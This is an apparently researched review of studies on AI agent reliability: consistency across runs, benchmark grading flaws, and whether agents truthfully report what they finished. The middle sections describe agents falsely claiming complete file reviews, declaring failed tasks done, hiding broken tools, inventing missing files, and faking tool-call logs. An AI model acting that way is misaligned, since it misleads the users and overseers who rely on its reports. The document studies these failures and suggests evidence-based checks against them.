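| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 27.6% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

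The column for all consistency also counts whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money in each run.

The agents' exact order depends on how the three dimensions are weighted. If consistency counts for half of the score and the other two dimensions for a quarter each, the second-place agent moves into first. If only robustness counts, the seventh-place agent comes first. But the broad ranking is fairly stable, because the same six agents stay at the top whichever dimension gets half of the weight.

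Reliability would still vary less than accuracy if its components were weighted differently. From the worst agent to the best, accuracy differs by 63 points, predictability by 41, and consistency and robustness by 15 each. Overall reliability is a weighted average of the last three, so it can't differ by more than 41 points under any weighting.

There is a better objection, which concerns the scales. Robustness is already close to its maximum for most agents, so it has little room to rise. Outcome consistency gives full marks for failing every time, and the agent in last place scores 0.80 on it largely because it fails most tasks in every run. The third-placed agent scores only slightly higher, at 0.85, but a user would notice an enormous difference between them. With K runs per task, the accuracy and the outcome consistency, C, together determine pass^2:

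$$\text{pass}^2 = \text{pass@}1-\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{1-C}{4}.$$

For K = 5, the last-place agent has a pass^2 of about 10% and the third-place agent about 75%. Two years of development may have done little to improve consistency as this score measures it, while greatly increasing the number of tasks that an agent completes every time.

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They accept this for a perfect agent, which always succeeds and can always be certain, but argue that current agents are far from perfect. They also advise users to look at the individual measures rather than the average. Pass^k is probably the most useful single number for somebody who wants a job done every month, because an agent can score well on it only by succeeding.

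### One hundred everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on everyday requests, such as arranging an appointment or sorting out freight charges. The researchers ran it in November 2026. To build the test, they started from more than ten million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share for research, and grouped similar ones into scenarios. Developers then built a workspace for each task, with emails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages, some of them out of date. The typical workspace holds 188 files, and the typical request is 43 words long. Two annotators had to approve each workspace, and two senior reviewers had to approve each finished task.

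The evaluation covered twelve models in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each of 100 tasks. One model didn't run in one harness, so there were 53,100 runs instead of 54,000. Programs graded ten of the tasks. A model judge graded the other 90 using rubrics with 721 criteria in all, of which 340 concern whether the work is right and 381 concern safety, such as keeping private information out of a reply. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

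The table lists seven of the twelve models. Its last column gives the pass^3 each model would have if it had the same independent chance of success on every task.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Pass^3 with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.2% |
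| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 10.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 0.7% |

GPT-6 Astra, the leader, succeeded at least once in three attempts (pass@3) on 75.1% of tasks. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, that figure would have been 94.7%, and the share of tasks on which it succeeded all three times (pass^3) would have been half as high. Both differences mean that some tasks are far harder for Astra than others. Averaged over all models and harnesses, pass@1 was 44.4%, pass@3 was 61.2% and pass^3 was 28.2%. Equally hard tasks would have given a pass@3 of 82.8% and a pass^3 of 8.8%.

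Astra's three figures also determine how its attempts were distributed. It succeeded on all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks, twice on 14.8%, once on 11.5% and never on 24.9%. These are averages over harnesses and levels of effort, so a few of the differences between attempts come from those settings. On a task from this collection, a second attempt succeeds 86% of the time after a success but only 23% of the time after a failure. Even a user who notices a failure therefore usually can't fix it by simply asking again.

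The harness made little difference on average, with scores ranging from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw across the five harnesses. OpenClaw, whose foundation employs the paper's lead author, led another harness, Pi, by 0.01 percentage points. The choice of harness can matter much more for a particular model. Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of attempts in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, and Astra's pass^3 was 54.7% in Codex and 37.7% in Claude Code. A reliability figure measured in one harness may therefore be wrong for the same model in another.

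More reasoning effort raised the scores of eleven of the twelve models and lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's by 4.1 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 19.1 points, but the three leaders gained only 2.9 to 4.2, so fixing their remaining failures evidently requires something other than more thinking time.

### The dinner that 331 attempts half arranged

In one ShellBench task, an agent has to find a restaurant for four friends for that evening. It must write a short note that recommends one place, rules out the places that almost fit and names "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call". An old web page among the 180 files lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but according to an email sent that day, it is closed for a private party. Baan Thai has a table, but at the wrong branch. One friend can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame. Only Kesar Kitchen, which has already confirmed a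 booking, fits the budget, the allergies and the time.

Agents chose Kesar Kitchen in 522 of 531 attempts, but they met all nine criteria in only 152, a success rate of 28.6%. In another 331, they failed a single criterion because they didn't name all the files the rubric required. Without that criterion, the success rate would have been 91%. Koc and colleagues point out that these 331 attempts got the same grade as a recommendation for a closed restaurant.

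Whether the 331 failed depends on what the task specified. The user explicitly asked for the files, with good reason, since their names let her check the choice without reading 180 documents. A note that names none of them gives her a recommendation that may be right but that she can't easily verify. Such a note fails under Anthropic's two-expert standard.

But the rubric requires more than the user requested. A note must name five records: the group chat, the calendar, a table of earlier restaurant bills, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. The user asked only for the files behind the "decisive" judgment on budget and timing, and two careful readers could easily disagree about whether that includes the group chat. A note that named only the other four would also have failed. The count of 331 doesn't separate such notes from those that named no files, so the true success rate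 is somewhere between 28.6% and 91%, and neither figure is a fair summary on its own.

The same question affects the whole benchmark, because 77 of the 100 tasks include at least one criterion about naming sources. Koc and colleagues could rescore the files that agents had left in 86 tasks. When they removed the source criteria from those tasks, Astra's pass rate on the full benchmark rose from 62.5% to 70.5% and GPT-6 Luna's from 18.8% to 31.9%. When they also removed the criteria on outdated information, Astra reached 74.7%. Codex also moved from fourth place among the harnesses to first, and OpenClaw from first to fourth. On the dinner task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed on source naming alone in eight of nine attempts in Codex, but only one of nine in OpenClaw.

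Other failures were more serious. In a freight-charge reconciliation task, which is close to the wholesaler's own work, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 40.3% of attempts. Across the benchmark, 9.9% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion still broke a safety requirement. However, some of these safety criteria partly measure completeness. The one failed most often in the publicly released tasks required the agent to make sure that somebody would collect a child from school, and an answer that didn't mention the child failed.

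The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested, and its grading adds some uncertainty. It agreed with human annotators on 89.9% of 278 decisions about single criteria. The annotators confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Because one failed criterion fails the whole attempt, wrong fails would make agents look worse than they are. The judge also passed 12 of the 76 criteria that annotators considered unmet, a false acceptance rate of about 16%. The rate over all decisions may differ because the researchers chose the sample partly by verdict.

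Nobody compared the judge's grades with people's on whole tasks. In a separate check, the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Inconsistent grading makes an agent look less consistent than it is, so it probably accounts for some of the gap between Astra's 75.1% and 48.8%.

### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

An agent may fail a task it has completed before because its environment, its reading of the request or its plan has changed. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. They used OSWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer by clicking and typing. In ten attempts at each task, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks (pass@10) and every time on about 36% (pass^10), so it succeeded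 on some attempts but not all on about 42%.

The researchers first tested whether randomness caused the inconsistency. A model normally picks each next word partly by chance, and they could switch this off in three smaller open models. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but it fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Even without random choices, each model's pass^3 remained well below its pass@1. Making an agent follow one fixed plan in every run didn't reliably help either.

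Some of the remaining variation came from the computer. The researchers made cosmetic changes to the agent's screen that didn't affect the task, and compared the results with three runs in the unchanged environment. To test the effect of ambiguous instructions, they rewrote each request to include the grading program's success criteria without giving away the solution. In another experiment, a simulated user let the agent retry up to five times, with or without an explanation of what had gone wrong. The table gives the resulting pass^3 for three stronger models.

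| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified request | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without an explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified request and a plan from earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

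Clarifying the request helped GPT-5 more than five unexplained retries did, with a net increase of 48 in the number of tasks it completed three times out of three. Clarification and retries had nearly the same effect on Claude, while Kimi gained much more from the retries.

These gains are an upper estimate of what clearer instructions could do for a user. The researchers took the missing details from the grading program, and some may be requirements that no reasonable person would have inferred, like the undisclosed file location in Terminal-Bench. In the simulation, the user also knew when an attempt had failed. The finance manager can supply missing details because she knows what she wants, but she often can't tell whether an attempt has failed.

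The last row of the table shows the effect of revising the agent's plans. After several runs at each task, a model compared the successful attempts with the failed ones and wrote a plan for the next runs. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 61.8% after the first round of this and to 65.1% after the second. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2%, then rose to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Claude's tendency to solve tasks with code produced changes that weren't visible to the model writing the plan. This method, too, depended on knowing which earlier runs had succeeded.

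A smaller study also found that unclear requests make agents less consistent. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six older models ten times each on 19 tasks with simulated office tools. When a request was deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the details agents passed to their tools varied much more from run to run. Most of this variation was harmless, like a different spelling of a name in a search, and it didn't predict failure. Failure was more common when agents varied which tools they used and in what order. Where agents used nearly the same sequence every time, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where the sequence varied more.

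This suggests that a user could check a new run without an answer key by comparing its steps with those of earlier runs that a person had approved, and looking more closely when they differ. Yagubyan found that 60% of differences between runs first appeared in one of the first two steps, so comparing only the early steps might still be useful. This result is tentative because it comes from only 19 tasks. An agent can also take the same wrong steps every time, which the comparison would not reveal.

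### Longer tasks

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy fell on GAIA's harder questions, while outcome consistency rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others. A model that fails the hardest questions almost every time is very consistent on them. For most models, the time and money that agents spent also became less predictable on hard questions.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, relates success to the length of a task, measured as the time that a skilled person needs for it. It fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success in half of the attempts, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success in four out of five. The curve has the form

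$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines.

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of eight hours and β is 1. Its 80% time horizon is then two hours, and the curve predicts 99% success only for tasks that take a person less than five minutes. With a steeper decline, at β = 2, the 80% horizon would be four hours and the 99% horizon about 48 minutes. The 50% horizon is eight hours in both cases, so a user who needs dependable work should ask for at least the 80% horizon.

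Even the 80% horizon covers a mix of tasks, and only repeated runs could show whether the failures always fall on the same ones. METR's tasks also come mainly from software work with clear criteria for success, so they offer little guidance on a two-hour reconciliation with missing invoices and a supplier who bills twice. A horizon for 99% success would be even less reliable, because it would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve where failures are rare.

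## Whether agents report truthfully what they finished

The finance manager could work with an agent that gets the reconciliation wrong one month in five if it told her which months were wrong, because she could redo those herself. The agent's claims to have finished help her only if it makes them less often when it has failed than when it has succeeded. Researchers test this by comparing an agent's final message with the log of its tool calls or with the resulting state of the files and database.

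Comparing an agent's report with its log can reveal an overclaim, which is a report of work that the log shows the agent didn't do. A wholesaler's agent would overclaim if it reported checking all 140 invoices after opening only 96. Its conclusion about the invoices could still be right, since the other 44 may all have been in order. Comparing the report with the resulting state can reveal a false success, which is a claim that a task was completed when it wasn't, such as a report of a refund that isn't in the database.

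### File reviews that the agents could have finished

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents overclaim when nothing prevents them from doing the work. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five file reviews: a security audit of a billing service, a check of an infrastructure configuration, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a review of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan drawn from 519 documents about a software team's backlog. The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each review, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. They asked the agents to report how they had scoped their work.

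A program counts a file as opened if the output of the agent's tools contains at least one line that occurs in that file and no other. The agent may have read the file directly, seen the line in search results or had a subagent (a helper agent to which it hands part of the work) read it. A list of file names doesn't count. This measure is generous, since 17.8% of the runs that opened every file covered less than half of the lines.

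Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of unopened files. It sorted the incomplete runs by whether the agent admitted that it had left files unopened, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed a full review. The table shows each outcome as a share of all runs for six of the models.

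| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

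Smyth and colleagues call the runs in the last two columns misleading. These runs make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 55% of all runs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened just 1 of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full.

Some of the runs where the agent didn't mention the gap are open to dispute. A one-page brief on a service's main security risks doesn't obviously require anyone to open every file, and a competent reviewer might search for dangerous patterns instead. In the release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it never opened 85 of them, and careful readers could disagree about whether the statement is misleading.

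No such doubt applies to a false claim to have read everything, which agents made in 409 runs. Agents opened every file in only 366 runs, so at most 366 could have included a true claim of this kind. A claim of full review was therefore true less than half the time in these tests.

The researchers had the judge grade each incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether an agent had made a false claim or only failed to mention the unfinished work. Repeated grading measures only the judge's consistency, and a person might classify some runs differently.

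The rates also depend on the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues developed the reviews by testing them on Claude Opus, and made the collections large and nested partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. An agent with a smaller task, such as reconciling a dozen invoices, may well report its work accurately.

### Missed defects and delegated reading

To test whether the skipped files mattered, the researchers planted 15 defects across the five reviews, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents missed 58.2% of the defects in runs where they falsely claimed a full review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they opened every file.

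This comparison doesn't show that false claims cause missed defects, and unread material is the more likely cause. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their tool output, and only 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted their gaps missed 76.8% of defects, more than agents that made false claims, partly because many of their runs were proof reviews, where the defects were especially hard to spot. All the incomplete runs together missed 57.5%, almost the same as the runs with false claims. False claims still do harm, because they remove the user's reason to look for the missed defects.

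In another 1,200 runs across six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues used prompts that differed only in whether they required or prohibited subagents. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among incomplete reviews, however, the share with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

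The researchers conclude that delegation increases coverage without improving honesty. A user would still be better off with it, because misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to 30.5% as many more reviews were completed. The rise in the share of misleading reports among incomplete reviews is harder to interpret, because the reviews left incomplete with delegation are a different set from those left incomplete without it. Delegation may have completed mainly reviews whose gaps an agent would have admitted. A coordinating agent may also not know which files its subagents skipped.

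### Failed tasks that agents reported as done

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The eight models failed 1,730 of the tasks. In 616 of these failures, or 6.2% of all conversations, the agent's last message reported a completed action, such as a refund to the customer's card.

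False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in these cases it tended to argue that the action must have worked instead of checking the records. Nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks were false successes, compared with only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage false claims, but warns that with only one telecom domain, the study can't separate this effect from other differences between the tasks.

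Advani identified the false successes by searching the closing messages of failed conversations for phrases such as "has been processed". These labels matched a person's in 91.5% of 200 cases. But the method doesn't establish that the reported action never happened, so an agent that cancelled one of two bookings and correctly reported that cancellation could still count as a false success.

AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated personal apps, avoids this difficulty because an agent can write "success" or "fail" to a database when it stops. In 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". These runs came from GPT-4o and other older models. Advani had to leave out runs that stopped without an entry and two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished.

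Advani had five models judge whether agents had really succeeded by reading their conversations, and measured how well the judges' scores separated real successes from false ones. The best result was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved it when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, the same judge scored 0.58, and giving it the full task specification didn't raise the best score. The judges evidently took confident wording as a sign of success. All five were older models, so current ones may do better.

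A simple classifier that looks only at which words and word pairs occur scored 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. Advani also reports that when the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. That comparison is biased against the judge, because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its set could have found only about 22% of the false successes. The discrimination scores are a better comparison, and the classifier's is still higher.

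The classifier is most useful for choosing which conversations a person should check, since half of those it flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. Its discrimination fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, so a company would need labelled examples from its own business. It scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but there it only had to distinguish false successes from failures the agents had already admitted, while a user needs to distinguish false successes from real ones.

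### Two robot studies with very different results

False claims of completion are easy to detect in robot tasks, because the object is either in the right place or it isn't. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled robot arms in 30 tasks, such as setting a table or standing dominoes in a row. A separate program judged success from the physical record, and the agent didn't see the verdict. In simulation, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared 82.1% of its failed episodes complete, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so for 70.9%.

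*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer false claims. Its agents attempted 25 simulated tasks three times each, also without learning whether they had passed. The three most successful combinations of model and harness claimed success in 15.0% to 34.2% of their failed attempts. The last column of the table shows how often each agent's claims of success were true.

| Study | Agent | Success rate | Failures with a success claim | Success rate after a claim |
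|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUIBench | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 70% | 82.1% | 74% |
| RUIBench | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 72% | 70.9% | 78% |
| CodeActionBench | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 73% | 15.0% | 95% |
| CodeActionBench | Claude Opus 5, the study's own harness | 49% | 34.2% | 73% |
| CodeActionBench | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 45% | 26.8% | 73% |

In RUIBench, Claude's claim that it had completed a task was very weak evidence of success, raising the probability only from 70% to 74%. In CodeActionBench, a completion claim from Astra raised the probability from 73% to 95%.

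A difference in models can't explain this gap, since GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex in both studies and succeeded about equally often. Chance probably doesn't explain it either. Astra claimed success in three of its 20 failures in CodeActionBench. That is a small sample, but if the attempts were independent, its true rate of false claims would be at most about 38%, still far below 70.9%.

Part of the difference comes from attempts that ended without a verdict. CodeActionBench limits tool calls and simulated time, and these limits ended between 15% and 44% of the three agents' failed attempts before the agent gave a verdict. Among failed attempts with a verdict, Claude Opus 5 claimed success about 48% of the time in either harness. Excluding attempts without a verdict raises Astra's rate only from 15% to 18%, so the limits explain very little of its gap.

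How an agent ends an attempt may matter more to whether it reports truthfully. In CodeActionBench, the agent uses the same command whether it has finished or can't continue, and must state whether it claims success by answering true or false. RUIBench has separate actions for completing the task and giving up. An agent in RUIBench that has carried out its planned movements may declare the task complete without knowing whether they worked, whereas the true-or-false question in CodeActionBench requires the agent to assess the result. The tasks and the feedback from the robots also differed, and neither study varied the closing command by itself. Researchers could test this explanation by adding the true-or-false question to RUIBench.

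The agents in RUIBench had often received enough information to notice that they had failed. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh model the agent's last camera images and asked it to judge the outcome. It recognised 70.2% of Claude's false claims and 80.9% of Astra's, although in Astra's case the judge was the same underlying model. Astra had made 92.1% of its false claims without looking at the scene again. Assessing the judge also requires knowing how often it rejected successful episodes, since a judge that rejected every episode would catch every false claim.

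### Asking agents to rate their own work

In CodeActionBench, agents answer a true-or-false question about whether they succeeded. Astra claimed success in 54 of its 55 successful attempts. Claude Opus 5's answers were much less reliable when it had failed.

A numerical rating would help the manager choose which jobs to check only if it separated successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues found no clear improvement in how well ratings did this on GAIA.

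An agent could also predict whether it will succeed before it starts, so that the user could do the riskier tasks themselves. Dong and colleagues asked small Qwen models to make such predictions about single replies, and the models did barely better than chance. Stronger agents may do better, but they would have to predict obstacles they haven't yet met.

### Broken tools and missing files

An agent that meets an obvious obstacle has a clear reason to report it. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 200 tasks with such obstacles and tested 11 models on them. GPT-5 judged whether each agent had disclosed the problem, and the table shows how often agents didn't.

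| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader is broken | Answered without reporting it | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answered without reporting it | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Used the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | Didn't report the failed download | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
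| The file to download doesn't exist | Didn't report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

Some agents went further and wrote the missing file themselves. In 22.3% of tasks that lacked a download tool and 45.0% of those in which the file didn't exist, agents did this without any hint that they had invented the contents. An agent could then analyse the invented file as if it were the requested document. GPT-5 also often wrote substitute files, but it labelled them as synthetic, so the researchers counted it as honest. It still failed to report the broken file reader in 62.5% of cases.

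The logs show that the agents often had the relevant information. In one task, an agent had to find the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, in a file. Its log contained "Dose found: None", but its answer gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

Many of the original requests demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. A list of possible doses, for example, may leave no place to report that the file wouldn't open. Guo and colleagues then removed this demand for three models with high rates of concealment. The rates fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Some of the original concealment therefore came from a conflict between following the format and reporting the problem, but much of it remained without that conflict.

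A second task in the same request also made agents somewhat less likely to report a problem with the first. When the researchers removed the analysis requested after a download, DeepSeek's rate of unreported failures fell from 90% to 70% and Kimi's from 90% to 76.3%, but GLM's hardly changed. The wholesaler's agent might omit a failed download of the bank statement if its message is mainly about the list of discrepancies.

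### Carelessness, lost context, habit or intent

One possible cause of false reports in long tasks is lost context, because an agent can't accurately describe work that has dropped out of the text its model receives. Smyth and colleagues made sure that each file collection fitted into the context window of every proprietary model, the amount of text it can process at once. The security audit took up only 3.5% of the smallest window, yet in one run Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files and claimed to have read the full source. Lost context can't easily explain that claim, but it may explain some false reports from the open models, for which the researchers couldn't rule it out.

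Carelessness fits much of the evidence. The robot agents rarely looked again before declaring success. Smyth and colleagues also gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve it. In some replies, the model restated the step in its correct textbook form, as if the fault weren't there, and claimed to have checked the proof line by line. It may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it instead of checking the proof it was given.

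But simple carelessness should also lead agents to report failure when they have succeeded, and they rarely do. The three agents in CodeActionBench claimed success in 27 of 99 failed attempts and reported failure in only 2 of 126 successful ones. Some of this imbalance would arise anyway, because an agent that doubts its success can keep working until it no longer does. The rest suggests that agents tend to describe work as finished.

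Models could learn such a tendency in training, if training rewarded reports that looked successful. Smyth et al. and Guo et al. both favour this kind of explanation, but neither group varied how a model was trained, so their experiments can't confirm it.

Intent is the hardest explanation to test. Guo and colleagues use the word "deception" whenever an agent's report indicates success and the log shows failure, whatever the reason. The Xarelto case shows that the agent had the correct information in its context, but not that it produced the answer in order to mislead. Better evidence would come from testing whether false reports become rarer when the agent has reason to expect that someone will read its log. If they did, carelessness alone would be a poor explanation. None of these five studies made that comparison.

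### Making reports more reliable

The easiest remedy is to ask for honesty. Guo and colleagues told agents not to guess or simulate results and to report any problem promptly. Concealment fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM, so these agents could report many of the problems they had been leaving out. A manager should add such an instruction and leave room in the required format for "could not complete", but she can't rely on either when a quarter to a half of the problems still go unreported.

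Checks on individual actions helped less. Bai and colleagues had the harness tell the agent whether each grasp or placement had worked. In 60 episodes per condition, the agent claimed completion in 14 of 16 failures (87.5%) without this feedback, 13 of 16 (81.2%) with it, and 15 of 20 (75.0%) when the harness also tried to correct failed actions. The number of false claims barely changed, so there is no sign of a real improvement. Such checks can miss a failed task because a robot can grasp and place every domino successfully but leave them too far apart to topple one another.

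A change that reduces failures can also make the agent more likely to report the remaining failures as successes. When Claude could write short programs for the robot instead of commanding one action at a time, its success rate on three types of control rose from 57.8% to 75.6%. The share of failures it declared complete also rose, from 71.1% to 86.4%, but the number of false claims fell from 27 to 19 in 90 episodes. As with delegation, the user receives fewer false reports overall but is less likely to be warned when a task fails.

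Requiring evidence for each claim would address the problem more directly. Smyth and colleagues point to work on claim-to-evidence ledgers, which link individual statements in an agent's report to the actions or documents that support them. Their own measurement shows how part of this could work. A harness that records every tool call can list the files an agent never opened, without relying on a model's judgment, and attach the list to the report. In the security audit, the user would have seen 59 unopened files listed beside the claim of a full review. The manager could get the same kind of list for her invoices.

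The harness has to produce this evidence, because an agent's own account can be as unreliable as its conclusion. The prompts in OverclaimBench asked agents to describe the scope of their review, and the descriptions were often false. An agent that invents a missing file can also cite it as a source. Logs need protection against faked entries too. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts when it investigated the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

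A reliable log would prevent false claims about what an agent opened or changed, but it can't show that the work is correct. Agents missed nearly a third of the planted defects even when they had opened every file. For the wholesaler, a log could prove that the agent had opened both invoices for the same delivery, but someone would still have to notice the double billing.

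## How far tests, model judges, reviewers and proofs can be relied on

Any check on an agent's work can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. Audits of tests, reviewers and model judges have found both errors, often at rates high enough to change how much confidence a "pass" justifies.

### Program tests

Much of the evidence about tests comes from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks taken from public software projects. Each task starts from a fault that somebody reported and a developer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. The test harness then runs tests that the old code fails and a proper fix should pass, and older tests that show whether anything else has broken. The model's code has to pass all of these tests, and the model never sees them.

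A small example shows how a test can reject right work. Suppose the wholesaler asks for a function that lists every invoice for a delivery that an earlier invoice already covered. This one is correct:

```python
def billed_twice(invoices):
    seen, repeats = set(), []
    for inv in invoices:
        if inv["delivery"] in seen:
            repeats.append(inv["number"])
        seen.add(inv["delivery"])
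    return repeats
```

But the test file begins with this line:

```python
from ledger import billed_twice, delivery_key
```

The tests import `delivery_key`, a helper function from the test writer's own solution. The request doesn't mention this helper, so the correct function fails with an import error.

A test can also accept wrong work:

```python
def billed_twice(invoices):
    return [b["number"] for a, b in zip(invoices, invoices[1:])
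            if a["delivery"] == b["delivery"]]

def test_billed_twice():
    invoices = [{"number": 1, "delivery": "D7"},
                {"number": 2, "delivery": "D7"}]
    assert billed_twice(invoices) == [2]
```

This version compares each invoice only with the one before it, so it misses a repeated delivery if any other invoice comes in between. The function passes the test because the test contains only two invoices, with nothing between them.

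OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how often SWE-bench's own tests rejected correct solutions. In 2024 the company had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It later re-examined 138 of those 500, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every one they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the code that a correct fix didn't need. In another 18.8%, they required behavior that the problem description left out, and 5.1% had other flaws.

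In one problem, from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the problem description doesn't mention, much as in the first example above. In another, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developer had fixed three faults at once. The description covers only one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often failed after fixing the fault they were told about.

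The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 hard problems, but it means that at least 82 of the full 500, or 16%, were still flawed after all those reviews. Some models passed flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning showed that it remembered the required parameter from the software's release notes. A pass on such a problem is evidence of what the model read in training, but is weak evidence that it could fix an unfamiliar fault.

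OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. A researcher, working with agents that could run the code, made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4%. Teams of five engineers per task judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. That range is lower partly because a broken task can still be solvable.

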